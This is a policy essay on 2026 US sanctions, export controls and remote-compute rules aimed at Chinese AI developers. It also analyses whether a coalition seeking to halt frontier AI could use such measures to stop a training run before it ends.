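Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files about the company's AI systems to his own cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). In 2023, while still at Google, he founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal (ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)).

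On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Beijing venture capital firm MiraclePlus, two of MiraclePlus's funds, and a partnership that one of those funds owns outright. The department acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a January 2023 law that requires sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. The government had used the law only once before, in February 2026, against a Russian businessman, his company Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates (King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026)).

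When the target is a company, the law requires the president to impose at least five of twelve listed penalties. The table describes the five that OFAC applied to the MiraclePlus funds and how each, used alone, might affect a large AI developer.

| Penalty | What it forbids | Likely effect on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Any American dealing with the entity or its property, except imports of goods | Ends nearly all American business at once |
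| Loan limit | US financial institutions lending it more than $10 million in any 12 months | Small; the developer borrows at home |
| Foreign exchange ban | Currency deals under US jurisdiction in which it has an interest | Moderate; banks elsewhere can still exchange some currencies |
| Bank transfer ban | Payments under US jurisdiction in which it has an interest | Large; stops most dollar payments |
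| Investment ban | Americans buying significant amounts of its shares or debt | Depends on how much American money it needs |

For MiraclePlus, the last four penalties add little, because blocking already stops Americans from lending to it, investing in it or processing its payments. They would matter more for a company that the United States was unwilling to block. Blocking Alibaba, for example, would disrupt thousands of merchants and leave American shareholders unable to sell their shares, whereas an investment ban would mainly affect its access to capital. Members of a halt agreement could use a similar range of penalties, starting with a mild one and adding others if a developer continued frontier development.

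### Why the government went after the investor

Sanctions on Zhisuan alone would have achieved little, because it was a young company and American authorities had arrested its founder, Ding, in March 2024. MiraclePlus, which invests in Chinese technology start-ups and trains their founders, is a more significant target. Ding applied to its training programme and cited his experience with Google's internal systems, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026), and MiraclePlus then gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake.

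Other investors now have a reason to ask how a founder came by such knowledge. They face the same comparison as the bank discussed earlier. In an invented example, a fund expects to make $1 million from one small stake, and its business with American investors and banks is worth $500 million. The fund should turn the founder down if it thinks the chance of sanctions is above 0.2 per cent. Early investors usually spread their money over many companies, so a single company is rarely worth a risk to the whole fund.

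The sanctions may also hurt start-ups that had nothing to do with Ding. A company in which MiraclePlus holds a small stake is not blocked, because the ownership rule applies only to stakes of 50 per cent or more. But American investors could not buy MiraclePlus's shares in that company, and would need to check that MiraclePlus gained nothing from a new round of funding. Some would probably choose a different start-up. This caution could help a halt coalition by keeping investors away from anyone close to a frontier AI project, but it would also discourage them from funding permitted work.

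The effect inside China is likely to be much smaller. OFAC's notice lists the two funds' other names as Miracle Plus RMB Fund I and II, which suggests they raise and invest renminbi. A renminbi fund that backs companies in Beijing can pay them without using a bank in New York. The penalties also came late, three and a half years after Ding finished copying the files described at his trial.

### Zhipu and the Pentagon list

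The United States has also taken non-financial measures against Chinese AI developers. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department put Zhipu, a Beijing developer also called Z.ai, on the Entity List. The department said the company's research was helping to modernise China's armed forces, which Zhipu disputed.

The United States already restricted sales of the best AI chips to every company in China, so the listing blocked little that Zhipu could still buy. Zhipu still raised more than $500 million by selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The listing also did not clearly prevent the company from renting chips in foreign data centres, a practice the Commerce Department moved to restrict only in November 2026. On 23 November, 22 months after the listing, Zhipu released another model, GLM-5.4, although a larger one was behind schedule (The Business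 Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)).

In June 2026 the Defense Department added Alibaba, Baidu and other companies to its list of "Chinese military companies". The list then had 188 entries, up from 134, according to *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026). Legally, the list mainly restricts what the Pentagon may buy. Americans can still own shares in the listed companies and trade with them.

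Investors did not seem very worried. The day before the notice was due for publication, Alibaba's shares fell by 1.4 per cent in Hong Kong and Baidu's rose by 0.5 per cent, on a weak day for the market. Legal experts told Liu that the companies' reputations could suffer and that limits on American investment might follow. Such a warning gives a company time to find other investors before a real penalty arrives, much as Huawei used its warnings to stockpile chips.

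### The threat against Moonshot

Moonshot AI, another Beijing start-up, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026), the model matched the best American ones, and anyone could download it. Five days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would examine whether Chinese developers had stolen from American ones and could sanction them if they had.

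The alleged theft was distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can be much cheaper than working out how to produce equally good answers independently. American companies use distillation too, often to make small versions of their own large models, but most forbid outsiders from distilling their models.

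On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. According to Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026), he presented no evidence that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Claude Fable 5's answers, and researchers disagreed over whether it would have had time to do so. Kratsios also said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (ChinaTechNews, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026).

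The chip accusation fits existing law better than the distillation accusation. Export rules cover the chips, and investigators can look for servers, invoices and shipping records. It is much less clear whether distillation counts as theft of a trade secret, because the developer sells the model's answers to the public. Copying them may break the terms of service without exposing a secret. A president could avoid the question by declaring an emergency and freezing Moonshot's assets under the 1977 act, but other countries might then be less willing to cooperate.

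Banks would also struggle to detect distillation. Kratsios said that Moonshot had switched between methods of access to avoid detection. If a developer spreads its questions over many accounts, each payment can look like an ordinary subscription. The company that sells access to the stronger model can see the questions sent from each account, so it is better placed than a bank to find the pattern.

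The Treasury does not appear to have carried out its threat against Moonshot by early December. It is unclear whether the threat had any effect. It may have discouraged some foreign customers, but Moonshot had already trained and published Kimi K3, and no sanction could withdraw the copies people had downloaded.

### Megaspeed and other suppliers in Southeast Asia

In November 2026 the United States penalised companies in third countries that it suspected of supplying China. On 23 November the Commerce Department announced that it was adding Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, and six other firms to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that the rule lists three of the firms in Singapore, three in Malaysia and one in Thailand. One of the Singapore firms, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according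 to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

The department cited a "significant risk" that the firms were diverting advanced chips or would divert them. It did not have to show that they had diverted any. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal means to defend itself.

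The decision took a long time, even though the supplier had already acted:

- In 2024 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to the company.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and questioned the chief executive.
- In November 2026 the Commerce Department listed Megaspeed.

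Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the government required it to. The listing may still stop smaller distributors from supplying the company, but it does not remove the chips the company already has.

ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) describes the public dispute over the delay. The listing came after Jensen Huang briefly lost his job as head of Nvidia over a scandal involving a former Megaspeed executive. Bessent said other departments had wanted to list Megaspeed and blamed the delay on Commerce, which "had the pen". President Trump defended his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying he was being careful not to upset China. A Republican senator proposed a law that would require Commerce to decide within 30 days.

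There was also a dispute over whether the listing covered AI chips made abroad. Commerce usually adds a footnote to such entries to make clear that they cover goods made abroad with American technology, but it left the footnote out this time. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule that missed foreign-made goods would have the same weakness as the first Huawei listing. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing could block sales of AI chips at all. The department replied that its existing rules on advanced computing already covered every AI chip shipped abroad. If that is right, the footnote was unnecessary, but a halt coalition would do better to remove such doubts before suppliers can exploit them.

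The listing resembles a secondary sanction, but it depends on American control over the chips. It doesn't freeze Megaspeed's bank accounts, so Chinese customers could still pay to use equipment the company already runs. The Business Times, citing The New York Times, reported that Speedmatrix, one of the listed Malaysian firms, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. An asset freeze might have interrupted such a contract, although the companies could have tried to pay in another currency.

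The governments concerned were fairly cooperative. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country did not want companies to use it to get round American controls, and that its own investigation was continuing. Singapore risked losing access to American chips over trade it said it did not want, whereas the EU's blocking statute was meant to protect trade that European governments supported.

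### The companies the United States left alone

The committee that runs the Entity List approved more than 100 other Chinese companies for listing in 2025, but the administration did not list them. The committee's approval normally leads to a listing. The companies include DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, and the memory maker CXMT. Reuters revealed the decision in June 2026, and its sources said the administration feared worse relations with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). A senior State Department official had already said that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations.

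CXMT may be the more important omission because it could relieve Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory. The Pentagon put CXMT on its own list in June, but American suppliers can still sell the company equipment that is otherwise allowed.

The administration has also suspended a rule that closed a large gap in the Entity List. Under the affiliates rule of September 2025, a listing automatically covered any company at least half owned by listed firms, as an asset freeze already does, so a developer could no longer buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The rule was in force for about six weeks before the Commerce Department suspended it for a year. In November 2026 the department extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026)).

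China could retaliate strongly because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals needed to make the powerful magnets in electric motors, missiles and many industrial machines. It introduced export controls on some rare earths in April 2025 and widened the controls sharply that October, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Like the foreign direct product rule, the October rules applied to some goods made abroad, in this case those containing small amounts of Chinese material. Under the rules, China would also decide case by case whether to allow exports for advanced chips and for AI with military uses.

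Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025, and the two governments suspended several of their restrictions. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the extension of the American suspension as part of the same truce. The main suspensions now end within weeks of each other.

| Government | Measure on hold | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|
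| United States | Extension of listings to majority-owned affiliates | 10 January 2027 |
| China | October 2025 controls on rare earths, industrial diamonds and battery technology | 10 January 2027 |
| China | Export controls on 16 US entities | About 10 January 2027 |
| China | Controls on sales of another group of minerals to the United States | 27 January 2027 |

The Chinese dates come from Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026), Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) and The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). Because the dates match, either side can easily restore its controls if the other does.

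Officials may also have held back because they had weak evidence against some of the companies, or because they wanted to keep the listings to use in negotiations. But the matching deadlines, Trump's remark about Lutnick and the account given to Reuters all suggest that fear of Chinese retaliation was a large part of the reason. The choice of targets fits this explanation, since sanctions on Zhisuan and Megaspeed did China little harm, while listing more than 100 companies at once could have ended the truce.

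A halt coalition without China would face the same threat, and its members would need rare earths for far more than AI chips. If they believed that a training run could kill everyone, they might accept greater losses than the United States would in 2025 and 2026, when it was only protecting a technological lead. They could also stockpile the metals and pay for refineries outside China before imposing any measures. Refineries take years to build, so they would have to start well before they needed to act.

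The United States may have been more restrained than it needed to be. Its rule on rented computing took effect on 19 November and it listed Megaspeed four days later, yet China extended its suspension of mineral controls on 24 November. China may have been prepared to tolerate both measures. It may also have been honouring an understanding from the summit between Xi and Trump the week before, or it may not yet have decided how to respond.

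Congress could soon make it harder for the administration to hold off on restrictions. ChinaTechNews reported in November that three bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment were likely to become part of the annual defence legislation. If Congress makes restrictions mandatory, suppliers will have more reason to expect them to last, which helps keep the technology from Chinese developers. But the president will also have less to offer China in return for a concession.

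### Beijing's replies

Since 2021, China has had the legal means to punish companies that comply with foreign sanctions. Its blocking rules, issued that January, let the Commerce Ministry forbid Chinese companies to obey foreign laws that improperly restrict their trade with third countries. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed in June, lets the government freeze the assets of, refuse visas to and ban dealings with people and organisations that help to make or carry out sanctions against China. Chinese companies can also sue anyone who carries out such sanctions against them.

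These laws give a foreign bank a second risk to weigh. A bank that keeps MiraclePlus as a client may lose its dollar account, but if it closes MiraclePlus's account in Shanghai, it may be sued or lose business in China. The bank's choice depends on which market is worth more to it and which government it thinks is more likely to act. In 2024, despite the law, China's own large state banks refused payments from Russia to protect their dollar business.

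Beijing's replies to the American measures of 2026 varied a good deal. On 22 June it answered the Pentagon list by putting 10 American entities on its export control list, which restricts selling them goods with military uses, and by barring government bodies from buying the products of 46 American companies (Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop wrongdoings of adding Chinese firms* (2026)). All the targets had military links, so the penalties had little effect on ordinary trade.

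China at first responded to the threat against its model makers only with a statement. Its Commerce Ministry called the threat "AI hegemony", said that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and noted that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). Those start-ups have a commercial interest in cheap models, but sanctions would also hurt them, and they are inside the United States. A halt coalition would face similar objections if a non-member offered a powerful model for free.

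After the October designations, the ministry promised "necessary measures" without naming any. It said China's progress in AI had come from long investment in research and had nothing to do with stolen secrets. China had taken stronger countermeasures in August, including tighter controls on exports of drone parts, in response to steps by the US Federal Communications Commission and the Department of Homeland Security. The ministry called even that response restrained, and said it would go further if the United States added new restrictions (Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026)).

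On 1 December, China's commerce ministry objected to an advisory about the risks of doing business in China, which three US government bodies had issued the day before. The ministry accused them of interfering in China's internal affairs, according to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026). The dispute was not specifically about AI.

### Sanctions and talks on AI safety

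Sanctions on AI companies could make it harder for the United States and China to agree on limits for AI. An agreement would require each government to let the other check sensitive facilities, and Chinese officials may refuse if they think Washington's real aim is to keep them behind. The phrase "AI hegemony" suggests that some already see American policy this way. Beijing has also broken off safety talks over other disputes, suspending nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

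Those who favour pressure reply that China negotiates when it has something to gain or lose, and that the two governments have talked about AI throughout the dispute over chips. The governments held their first official dialogue on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, after two rounds of American chip controls. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. On this view, sanctions and export controls give the United States something to offer in a later agreement.

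Events in 2026 give some support to the second view. On 21 October the Commerce Ministry condemned both the new sanctions and an American order that federal civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI, but in the same statement it asked the United States to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in November and planned a further meeting at the G20 summit. However, a ministry can say it favours dialogue without committing to anything, and continued meetings do not show that either side is closer to accepting inspections.

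The damage from a sanction may depend more on the reason for it than on its severity. In 2026 the United States restricted Chinese developers while American developers continued to build more capable models, so China could easily see the safety argument as a cover for competition. Under the MIRI draft, the same limits would bind them too, and American inspectors would have to accept Chinese inspectors working alongside them.

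## Whether sanctions can act before a training run ends

A training run lasts weeks or months. Iran and North Korea each took nearly two years to make a concession under financial pressure, and Russia has kept fighting for almost five years. Sanctions would therefore take effect too late if the only way to stop a run were to persuade the government hosting it. Suppliers and banks react much faster, sometimes within a day, so a coalition might still stop a run that depends on them.

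### Four delays

Members first have to detect the project. Their governments then have to issue an order, and suppliers and banks have to comply with it. If the project can continue without those suppliers, the host government also has to change its policy.

The table gives dates for each delay. Most come from the earlier cases, and two are new. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes how researchers inferred chip smuggling from trade statistics. *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reports on a rule that was still under discussion.

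| Delay | Case | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Binance theft | 29 October 2026 | FBI names the culprits | 2 days |
| Detection | Chips smuggled through Malaysia | 2024 and 2025 | 17 September 2026 | Over 8 months |
| Order | Freeze of Russia's reserves | 24 February 2022 | Early March 2022 | About a week |
| Order | US rule on rented computing | 31 August 2026 or earlier | 19 November 2026 | At least 80 days |
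| Order | Megaspeed listing | 2024 | 23 November 2026 | About 2 to 3 years |
| Compliance | Freeze of Binance funds | 29 October 2026 | 30 October 2026 | About a day |
| Compliance | SWIFT and Russian banks | 1 March 2022 | 12 March 2022 | 11 days |
| Compliance | TSMC and Huawei | 15 May 2020 | 14 September 2020 | 4 months |
| Change of course | North Korea shuts its reactor | September 2005 | July 2007 | 22 months, later reversed |
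| Change of course | Iran signs the interim deal | 31 December 2011 | 24 November 2013 | 23 months |
| Change of course | Russia's war in Ukraine | February 2022 | No change by December 2026 | Over 4 years |
| Change of course | China's support for Huawei | May 2019 | No change by December 2026 | Over 7 years |

The smuggling case shows how long detection can take when nobody has a reason to report the offence. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI published its analysis of the gap in September 2026, long after the servers had arrived. A government with customs officers and informants might have noticed sooner, but it would also need evidence about particular companies.

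The second delay depends mostly on political will. Western governments froze Russia's reserves in a week because the invasion was public and they had spent months discussing penalties. American officials had suspected Megaspeed for at least two years before they listed it. A coalition could shorten this delay by agreeing on penalties in advance, as Conjecture and ControlAI propose.

Let *D* be the time members need to detect a run, *O* the time to issue an order, *C* the time suppliers need to comply, and *T* the length of the run. Sanctions on suppliers interrupt the run only if

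*D* + *O* + *C* < *T*

The shortest examples in the table add up to about ten days, but they come from different cases, and no coalition has managed all three together. The rule on rented computing took at least 80 days to issue and gives existing suppliers another 90, for a total of at least 170 days, not counting the time needed for detection.

### How long runs, releases and chips last

Epoch AI looked at 38 leading language models and found that frontier training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also calculates that a run of more than about nine months makes little commercial sense, because a competitor that started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. If this trend continues, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, with estimates ranging from August 2025 to September 2029. Working back from May 2027, a typical frontier run at the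 end of 2026 would take between seven and eight months.

If issuing a sanctions order and securing compliance took 170 days, a coalition would have about six weeks to detect a seven-month run. It might have longer under a halt, because runs could last longer. The nine-month limit on run length assumes that better chips keep arriving, and a non-member that could not buy them would have less reason to stop a run and start again.

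New models appear much more often than that. On 16 September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that the group had tested their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, by 17 November. Releases two months apart may not each require a full training run, because developers can make such updates by training an existing model further. Even so, a project could produce several useful improvements while a coalition was still drafting its order.

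Each month of delay may also allow more progress than it used to. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses figures OpenAI published on how badly 13 of its models predict computer code they have not seen. This error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The data cover one company and one collection of code, so the pace may differ elsewhere.

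Installed chips last much longer than any run. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. For the five designs since Nvidia's V100 that had dropped out of frontier use, the median was 3.9 years and the range 2.3 to 4.5 years. A sanction that only blocks replacement chips could therefore take years to affect a project whose chips are new.

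Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. A coalition that noticed the construction would have far more time to act than one that noticed only the training run.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The clearest recent test of how quickly restrictions can be imposed is an American rule on rented computing. For years a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that its export controls did not cover computing power supplied over the internet. BIS repeated that advice in 2014.

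The Biden administration tried to restrict such rentals in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, which also set worldwide limits on chip exports. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that the gap appeared to have reopened. The gap stayed open for another 18 months.

BIS released the text of the new rule on 16 November 2026 and put it into force three days later. BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) explains that Commerce chose a type of rule that lets it skip most of the usual consultation. Companies can comment only after the rule has taken effect.

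Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that requires a seller to have a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to a covered company. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or a parent company with headquarters, in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

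"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. The newer B200 is faster, and *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the threshold at 330 of them. A developer cannot stay under the threshold by dividing a run between several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network.

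The rule also requires sellers to get a licence before sending new advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". The rule threatens a data centre's future supplies but doesn't switch off the chips it has. An operator that wants to expand every year has a lot to lose, but one that has all the chips it needs may decide to finish a profitable contract, like the bank in the earlier example that hardly used the dollar.

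Operators and lenders began to react long before the deadline. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) quotes the head of Liquid Compute, which tracks rental prices, as saying that Asian data centres were "trying to broker it into the US". Renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $7.19 an hour on 24 November, 7 per cent less than at the end of October, according to The Business Times. Some of that fall may have come before the rule or had other causes.

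Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. Within a week of the rule, investors and lenders were reassessing the risks, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Officials responded to the Megaspeed listing by the next day, advising data centres not to lease space or provide services to the seven listed companies, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

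### What Reuters' sources expect

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported in a story carried by The Business Times that the rule could delay two major Chinese models. The story relied on anonymous people familiar with the companies' plans, who also blamed some of the delay on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own measures against distillation.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the source said the American rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

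Moonshot usually releases a major model about every six months. It expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so that loss would delay Kimi K4 from perhaps around January 2027 to mid-2027 or later.

Cornelißen adds a third forecast, which The Information obtained from DeepSeek researchers. They estimated in October that Chinese models, then three to six months behind American ones, could fall nine months behind if distillation stopped completely.

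| Forecast | Cause | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 | Safeguards against distillation, in part | November 2026 | End of 2026 |
| GLM-5.5 | The November rule | End of 2026 | First quarter of 2027 or later |
| Kimi K4 | Complete loss of overseas computing | About January 2027 | Mid-2027 or later |
| Chinese models in general | Complete end to distillation | 3 to 6 months behind | 9 months behind |

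On these forecasts, the rule would delay Z.ai by up to three months, or longer if the model slipped beyond the first quarter, and the complete loss of overseas computing would delay Moonshot by at least six months. None of the sources expected either company to abandon its model. The Moonshot estimate is for a harsher restriction than the rule, which lets Chinese companies rent below the threshold and larger providers apply for licences.

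All four rows are predictions by insiders, and nobody has yet measured the rule's effect. The insiders may also have had their own motives, since an employee of a late project might prefer to blame Washington or a competitor, and a company seeking investment would want to play down the damage. If GLM-5.5 comes out by the end of December, the rule probably did little to delay it. A release in March would be harder to interpret, because the two causes would overlap.

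Moonshot has been looking harder for capacity in Europe, according to Cornelißen. The rule also applies to new chips for European data centres, so the search would help only if Moonshot found operators that could get a licence, stayed below the threshold or did not mind losing future supplies.

### What 750 chips can do in 90 days

The rule's threshold and its grace period can be checked against the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, 10²⁴ FLOP. Assume that a training run uses 40 per cent of an H100's maximum speed. If *N* chips run for *t* seconds, the total number of operations is

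*N* × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × *t*

A training run on 750 chips performs about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day. It passes the draft treaty's limit after about 39 days and reaches about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. With 16 H100s, the most the draft would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility, the run would take about five years to reach the limit.

The licensing threshold is too high for a halt, though it may be low for an export control. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, calls it low and says it covers almost any AI data centre. But a developer could rent 700 H100s without a licence and pass 10²⁴ FLOP in six weeks. If members gave 90 days' notice, they would have to set the threshold at about 325 chips to keep a new run within 10²⁴ FLOP during that period.

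The grace period matters more for larger customers. A developer already renting 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations by the deadline, thirty times the draft treaty's limit. It would also have a strong reason to do its most important run first. Using rented chips this way before the deadline would be similar to Huawei's stockpiling.

The result depends heavily on who controls the chips. The next table shows the result for the same 750 H100s if an order takes effect on the day the run starts.

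| Position of the chips | What the order can reach | Operations the project still gets |
|---|---|---|
| Owned and installed at home | Spare parts and later purchases | 10²⁴ by day 39; about 9 × 10²⁴ in a year |
| Rented by the month | The next month's contract | About 8 × 10²³ if the supplier stops after 30 days; 2.3 × 10²⁴ after 90 |
| Ordered but not delivered | The shipment | None |

A supplier that ended the contract after one month would stop the run nine days before the run reached the limit. With the 90-day grace period, the run would pass the limit seven weeks before the period ended.

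A developer could also resume a run after sanctions stopped it. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training so that they can recover from a fault. A developer that lost its rented chips could take the latest copy to another data centre and continue from there. Unless the coalition also stopped the second supplier from serving the developer, the first order would delay the project only by the time it took to move.

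### When a project rents its chips

Sanctions would work best against a developer that rented most of its computing abroad. The supplier's country would want American chips, its bank would need dollars, and the supplier could end the service without entering the developer's country. Many Chinese developers are partly in this position. Garcia Herrero says that Chinese companies dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia, and according to Cornelißen, The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to the development of Kimi K3.

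A large run would be hard to move or hide. Epoch AI lists xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Repeating it in 90 days would take about 160,000 H100s. Few data centres have that many, and their owners would notice a customer using them all for three months.

Losing rented chips would also disrupt more than the final training run. Most of developers' spending on research computing goes to other work, such as experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which draws partly on disclosures that two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, made when they sold shares in Hong Kong. Losing the chips would therefore disrupt a developer's work months before it was ready to start the final run.

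The threat of sanctions can act even earlier, and none of the four delays applies to it. A lender that expects a rule in two years may refuse to finance a data centre today. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the government told it to. If enough suppliers did the same, a coalition might never have to try to stop a training run before it ends. But its members would have to convince suppliers that the rule would come and would last. The United States announced one rule on rented computing and dropped it within four months, which would not have convinced many suppliers.

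### When the state owns the chips

A government that owns its chips, generates its own power and pays its engineers from the budget can finish a training run without foreign suppliers. The first three delays then hardly matter, because there is no supplier for a sanctions order to reach. Only the government can stop the run, and in the table's examples governments took at least 22 months to change course.

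China already has enough hardware to repeat the Grok 4 training run in 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into the country by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), and that these made up about a third of China's total computing power. A quarter of the smuggled chips would be enough for the run if one developer could gather and connect them. That would be difficult, because smuggled chips tend to arrive in small lots and end up with many owners.

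Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is closer to a usable example. It runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips, and Epoch AI estimates its computing power at about 105,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre. At 40 per cent of full speed, it would take four and a half months to perform as many operations as Grok 4's training run. The real efficiency would probably be lower, given DeepSeek's trouble with Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for some years, but says they can train on domestic ones at a higher cost when they have to.

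The number of chips inside China may also keep growing with American permission. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the United States would refuse licences to sell certain chips to China, and officials now decide case by case. A later sanction would not reach chips sold this way before a halt.

Most non-members would have nothing like this. A country with no chip factory and a few thousand imported processors could still exceed the draft treaty's limit, but it would need many years to repeat a frontier training run. For such a country, an order that stopped chip deliveries in time would matter more than any later pressure on its government.

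### Falling training costs

At $7.19 an hour, rented B300s could perform 10²⁴ operations for about $2 million, assuming they are at least as fast as B200s. A payment of that size would not look unusual to a bank. Training a model of a given ability also gets cheaper every year, as developers find methods that need fewer operations and chips deliver more computing power per dollar.

Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the operations needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third each year, with a range from a half to a sixth. If that continued, a run that now takes 750 H100s 39 days would take them 13 days after one year and just over four days after two. The developer could finish before its first monthly bill. It could instead keep the run at 39 days and rent 250 chips after one year or 83 after two, both well below the American threshold. To catch a model of the same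 ability, members would have to lower their threshold by two-thirds every year.

If a state already owns its chips, better training methods let it do more with the same cluster each year without new imports. These gains could outweigh the gradual loss of processors that fail and cannot be replaced, which is the main long-term effect of cutting off supplies. Freezing the state's money abroad would also matter less, because the state would need less of that money.

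According to Epoch AI, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and their cost is rising 3.5-fold a year. A non-member that tried to continue this trend would need more chips every year and so depend more on suppliers that a coalition might control. A non-member that only wanted to match the best pre-halt model would need fewer chips.

A halt might slow the improvement of methods, because many of the researchers who improve them work in countries that would probably be members. Researchers who kept working elsewhere could still use everything that developers had published before the halt began.

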